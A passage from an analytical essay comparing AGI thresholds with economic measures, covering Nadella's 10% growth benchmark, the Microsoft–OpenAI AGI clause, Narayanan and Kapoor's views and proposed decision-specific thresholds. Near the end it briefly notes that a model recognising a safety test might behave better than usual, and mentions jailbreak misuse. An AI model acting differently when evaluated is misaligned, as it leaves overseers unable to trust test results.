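Whether this is general depends again on the training process. If the agents only do the jobs they already know, they are equivalent to the fixed bank. If they keep learning from staff and can take on new jobs without engineers, they are equivalent to the training bank, restricted to one company. That second system can meet Chollet's definition, which lets anyone choose the range of tasks, though a bank's jobs are a narrow range. It can't meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because no single company does most of the economy's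 work. It can't meet Drexler's either, unless the company's work includes tasks such as designing spacecraft, which that definition covers.

In 2025, Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, introduced the term "Enterprise General Intelligence" for business AI agents that are both highly capable and consistent. It was responding to what it calls jagged intelligence, the tendency of models to do well at hard tasks and then fail at easy ones. A bank, for example, can't use a model that writes nine excellent memos but invents the borrower's profits in the tenth.

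Consistency, though, is a measure of performance rather than generality. A calculator is perfectly consistent, and Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level zero of their narrow scale. Salesforce's definition of "Enterprise General Intelligence" requires neither a wide range of tasks nor an ability to learn new ones, so it isn't general in any of the senses above. A firm could meet it with a few reliable agents that handle sales and customer service.

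## Whether economic impact is a better measure than an AGI threshold

A bank with 500 specialist models saves the same amount of money whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Some people conclude that firms and governments should stop asking when AGI will arrive and watch what AI does to the economy instead. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI creates value through many specialised uses, each of which takes work to set up.
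2. Firms adopt these uses gradually, so the value also arrives gradually.
3. No single level of capability marks the point at which the economy changes.
4. Firms and governments should therefore watch economic effects and not plan around a date for AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the first three premises in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). The atomic bomb clearly worked and affected the war at once, but they expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. A firm with a very capable model still has to build products around it, train its staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread in this way. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%.

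The first premise is about specialised uses, which don't require specialist models. Barclays, for example, runs client emails through Claude, a general model. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect general models to earn the most.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. McKinsey found no rise between 2025 and 2026 in the share of firms reporting that AI had added to their profits. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in about the same period, which is not gradual. Firms seem able to buy AI much faster than they can change how they work. In their later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a single release, such as the disappointing GPT-5, shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. That is sensible, but it also means that few events in any one year could count as evidence against their view.

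They cite OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, as evidence for the third premise. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, suggests that AI passed the threshold years ago, before ChatGPT, and compares this to crossing into another state without noticing the sign. The economy didn't change abruptly on either occasion. But disagreement about the date is weak evidence that no important threshold exists, since economists also disagree about when recessions began, even though recessions are important.

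Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the argument's fourth premise. They say whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the world as much as on the AI. For example, an AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people. An impact-based definition of AGI can therefore be met only after AI has spread, so it is useless for anticipating anything. They want governments to help useful and safe AI spread rather than wait for growth to reach a set figure. The best-known growth target comes from Nadella.

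### Ten per cent growth

In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, Patel asked the Microsoft chief executive what his company would do if its AI revenue reached $130 billion. Nadella replied that he would look first for economic growth. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce their own AGI milestones, and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He didn't treat 10% as a precise threshold, since in the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries.

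A world economy growing at 10% a year would double in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Few published estimates of AI's effect on growth come close to 10%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's very modest one to a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) instead starts from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It finds that each year of progress in the leading models cuts the time a task takes by 8%, and multiplies such savings by the share of work that AI can affect and by labour's share of costs.

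The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey on what would happen to the American economy if AI progressed very fast and surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The survey's growth forecasts in the table come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
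| Acemoglu | Modest gains over ten years | 0.12% extra |
| Goldman Sachs | Widespread adoption over ten years | 0.7% extra |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Ten more years of better language models | 1.8% extra |
| Median economist in the survey | AI surpasses people at most tasks | 3.5% in total by 2050 |
| Median AI expert in the survey | AI surpasses people at most tasks | 5.3% in total by 2050 |
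| Aschenbrenner | Very rapid progress | 30% or more by 2030 |

The survey's rapid scenario would satisfy most definitions of AGI, but both groups' median forecasts for growth under it are below 6%. If these forecasts are right, AGI could arrive and still not meet Nadella's test for decades. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance. The experts disagreed mainly about how such capable AI would affect the economy, so a reliable date for AGI would not settle most of their disagreement.

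Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest sectors to hold back growth. Suppose, for example, that AI takes over 40% of the economy's work for free, and the people who did it move to the other 60%, where AI doesn't help. Output rises by two-thirds (1/0.6 = 1.67) and then stops rising. AI adds nearly 11% a year to growth and passes the test if this takes five years, but the same technology adds only 2.6% a year and fails if it takes 20.

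Falling prices can also hide progress. Suppose a bank buys 5,000 memos a year at $1,000 each, then AI cuts the price to $1 and the bank buys 50,000. Its spending falls from $5 million to $50,000, although it gets ten times as many memos. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but they weight each product by what people spend on it. Memos now have a hundredth of their old weight, so another tenfold increase in the number of memos would barely affect measured growth.

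Technology well short of AGI might pass the test. China's economy grew at nearly 10% a year for about three decades, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. The whole world can't catch up in this way, so sustained growth of 10% worldwide would be strong evidence of something new. But that growth could come from cheap energy, or from thousands of specialist models that can't learn a new job. The test measures something people care about more than AGI, but it doesn't show what kind of AI they have.

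### The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had its own reason to dislike AGI announcements. When Nadella gave that interview, OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached AGI.

The clause dates from July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once the board determined that the company had achieved AGI. The aim was to keep such a powerful technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. The contract became public in 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition used nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter but referred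 to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular. A collection of specialist models might therefore have met the Charter's definition without clearly meeting the contract's.

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". Under it, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of that maximum was then $92 billion, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirms from court documents that Microsoft was aiming for that return. The better-known figure of about $100 billion, given in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, covers OpenAI's early investors together.

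As a test of AGI, $100 billion in profit is even less reliable than 10% growth. Apple earns about that much in a year, mostly by selling phones. A company with the only good fraud model could also eventually earn that much, since the published accounts of the test include no time limit. OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year in October 2026. If it kept 20% of that as profit, it would earn $100 billion in ten years even if its AI never improved.

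AGI could also fail the profit test. If three companies each had an equally good AGI, competition might leave none of them with much profit. The same AGI could pass if only one company had it.

The contract avoided the problem of slow adoption, because the AI only had to be *capable* of generating the profits. But somebody had to forecast prices, competition and sales. Microsoft had to approve the method, even though it would lose rights if the AI qualified as AGI. The required profit had also risen by mid-2025, which raised the threshold for AGI for reasons unrelated to AI.

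By then OpenAI and Microsoft were openly in dispute. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft withheld its approval while it tried to get the AGI clause removed. As one compromise, they discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence, a much higher threshold. Meanwhile, OpenAI had stopped thinking of AGI as a single moment. The Decoder noted that OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

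Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early, since OpenAI alone could decide. A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed what would still depend on AGI:

| Microsoft's right or income | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
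| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

Microsoft had thus protected its most valuable right before it got rid of the clause, but the panel's decision would still have mattered. The Decoder put OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue, which would be about $10 billion a year at October 2026 sales. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) gives a larger total for the year to June 2026, but that covers all of Microsoft's commercial arrangements with OpenAI, and a finding of AGI wouldn't have ended them all.

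The panel never had to rule on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reasonably took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses. That was wrong about Microsoft at the time, because a contract can attach large consequences to a threshold even if the technology improves smoothly. But the companies' later decision supports the broader argument. Although they had billions of dollars at stake and could hire any expert they liked, they chose a date and a spending cap over a judgement about AGI.

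### How late economic figures warn

The most practical objection to watching the economy is that by the time AI's effect is visible in the figures, it may be too late to prepare. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year, and that this contribution doubles every year. In the fifth year it adds 1.6 points, which might be the first time anyone can tell its effect from a normal good year. In the eighth year growth passes 10%, which is Nadella's benchmark. A government that waited for clear evidence would have three years before then to change its schools, taxes and benefits, while a government that waited for the benchmark would have no time to prepare.

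Governments can look at earlier signs, such as hiring in exposed jobs or how many firms have redesigned their work. They can also run experiments like those behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which can measure the time a new model saves even before most firms have adopted it. These results provide economic evidence much sooner than growth figures do. The paper's estimate for the whole economy is weaker, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on research itself.

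Some dangers may never show up in economic data before they cause harm. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the models were too new to have affected the economy. Whether or not the order was proportionate, officials could not have learned from the models' earnings what someone could do with them after a jailbreak.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people confuse capability with power. Capability is what an AI can do in a test, while power is what people allow it to do in the world, such as spending money or running experiments without supervision. They think firms have good business reasons to keep AI under human oversight, and that regulation can add to those reasons. The distinction is useful for a bank, which can let a model draft memos without letting it approve loans. It is less reassuring when criminals can obtain a model, because the criminals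 then decide how much power to give it.

People can also hand over power without meaning to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives relying on AI for many of their biggest decisions. The post argues that an AI capable of filling this role would be close to AGI, even if it only gave advice. If executives nearly always followed that advice, they might have little real control despite their formal authority.

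### Mathematics and AI research

Private data can't explain the mathematical results of 2026, because no firm's archive contains solutions to unsolved problems. By July, someone using Anthropic's general model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can reverse another. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

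*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992–2025.

These results are good evidence that general ability can be worth more than specialised records when the task is to discover something new. They are weaker evidence that one model can do everything well, since a model that can settle a famous conjecture may still write a poor credit memo. AI companies may have trained their models heavily on mathematics because software can check many of the answers, as it can in programming contests.

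An economic measure would miss nearly all of this, since a counterexample in algebra earns almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite that as proof that capability and impact are different. But mathematics also shows how quickly a field can change when adoption is easy. A mathematician can use a proof as soon as it has been checked, without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. If change is gradual mostly because of such delays, we should not expect the same pace in fields that have few of them. Computer hacking and AI research may be two such fields.

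AI research matters most here because faster progress in it could speed up everything else. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out their differences with the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Both sides expect continuous progress, but the forecasters think it will accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research and could transform the world within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits to arrive year by year, as with earlier technologies.

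There are now signs of acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's records and found that the models' errors in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. This finding alone doesn't show how much AI contributed to the acceleration. It also doesn't show what general ability can do without private data, because AI companies have private code and records of past experiments to learn from. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

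Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2025 that they could be wrong about AI speeding up its own development, and called for early warning systems. They added that an AGI threshold wouldn't provide that warning, because an AI could match people at most work and still be poor at AI research, or be good at AI research and poor at most other work. This is their best argument against relying on an AGI threshold, and it applies equally to relying on economic growth. Measuring how much AI research an AI can do would give a better warning than either.

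### A threshold for each decision

These objections support thresholds, but not one threshold for everything. A bank's borrowers range smoothly from safe to risky, and the bank still needs a cut-off because it has to decide who gets a loan. It would use a different one to decide who gets a credit card. AI policy could work the same way:

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model with strong hacking skills | What attackers could do with it in a controlled test |
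| Whether to require outside checks on automated AI research | How much of a company's research AI can do without people |
| Whether a bank should let AI draft its memos | Errors and costs on the bank's private evaluation |
| Whether to pay for large retraining schemes | Hiring, hours and wages in the affected jobs |
| Whether to change long-term tax plans | Economic growth over several years |

The first two need capability tests, because the harm could come before any economic effect. The last two need economic figures, because a model that could replace accountants has little effect on accountants until firms use it. Even then, retraining might not achieve much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists predicted that under rapid AI progress, retraining would bring roughly 2.8 million more Americans into the labour force and add 0.2 percentage points to growth.

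The October 2025 agreement included narrower thresholds alongside AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft would face limits on computing. OpenAI could also release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. The amount of computing used is much easier to verify than AGI, but a fixed limit becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with the same amount.

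Narrow thresholds still have some of the problems of an AGI threshold. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it more useful, and a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual. The test's designers can also choose the wrong cut-off. The bank in the credit-memo pilot reduced this risk by fixing its thresholds in advance. But the bank had good reason to want an accurate answer, because it would bear the losses from bad memos, whereas a developer deciding whether its own model is too dangerous to sell has a reason to prefer a particular answer, as OpenAI and Microsoft both did about AGI.
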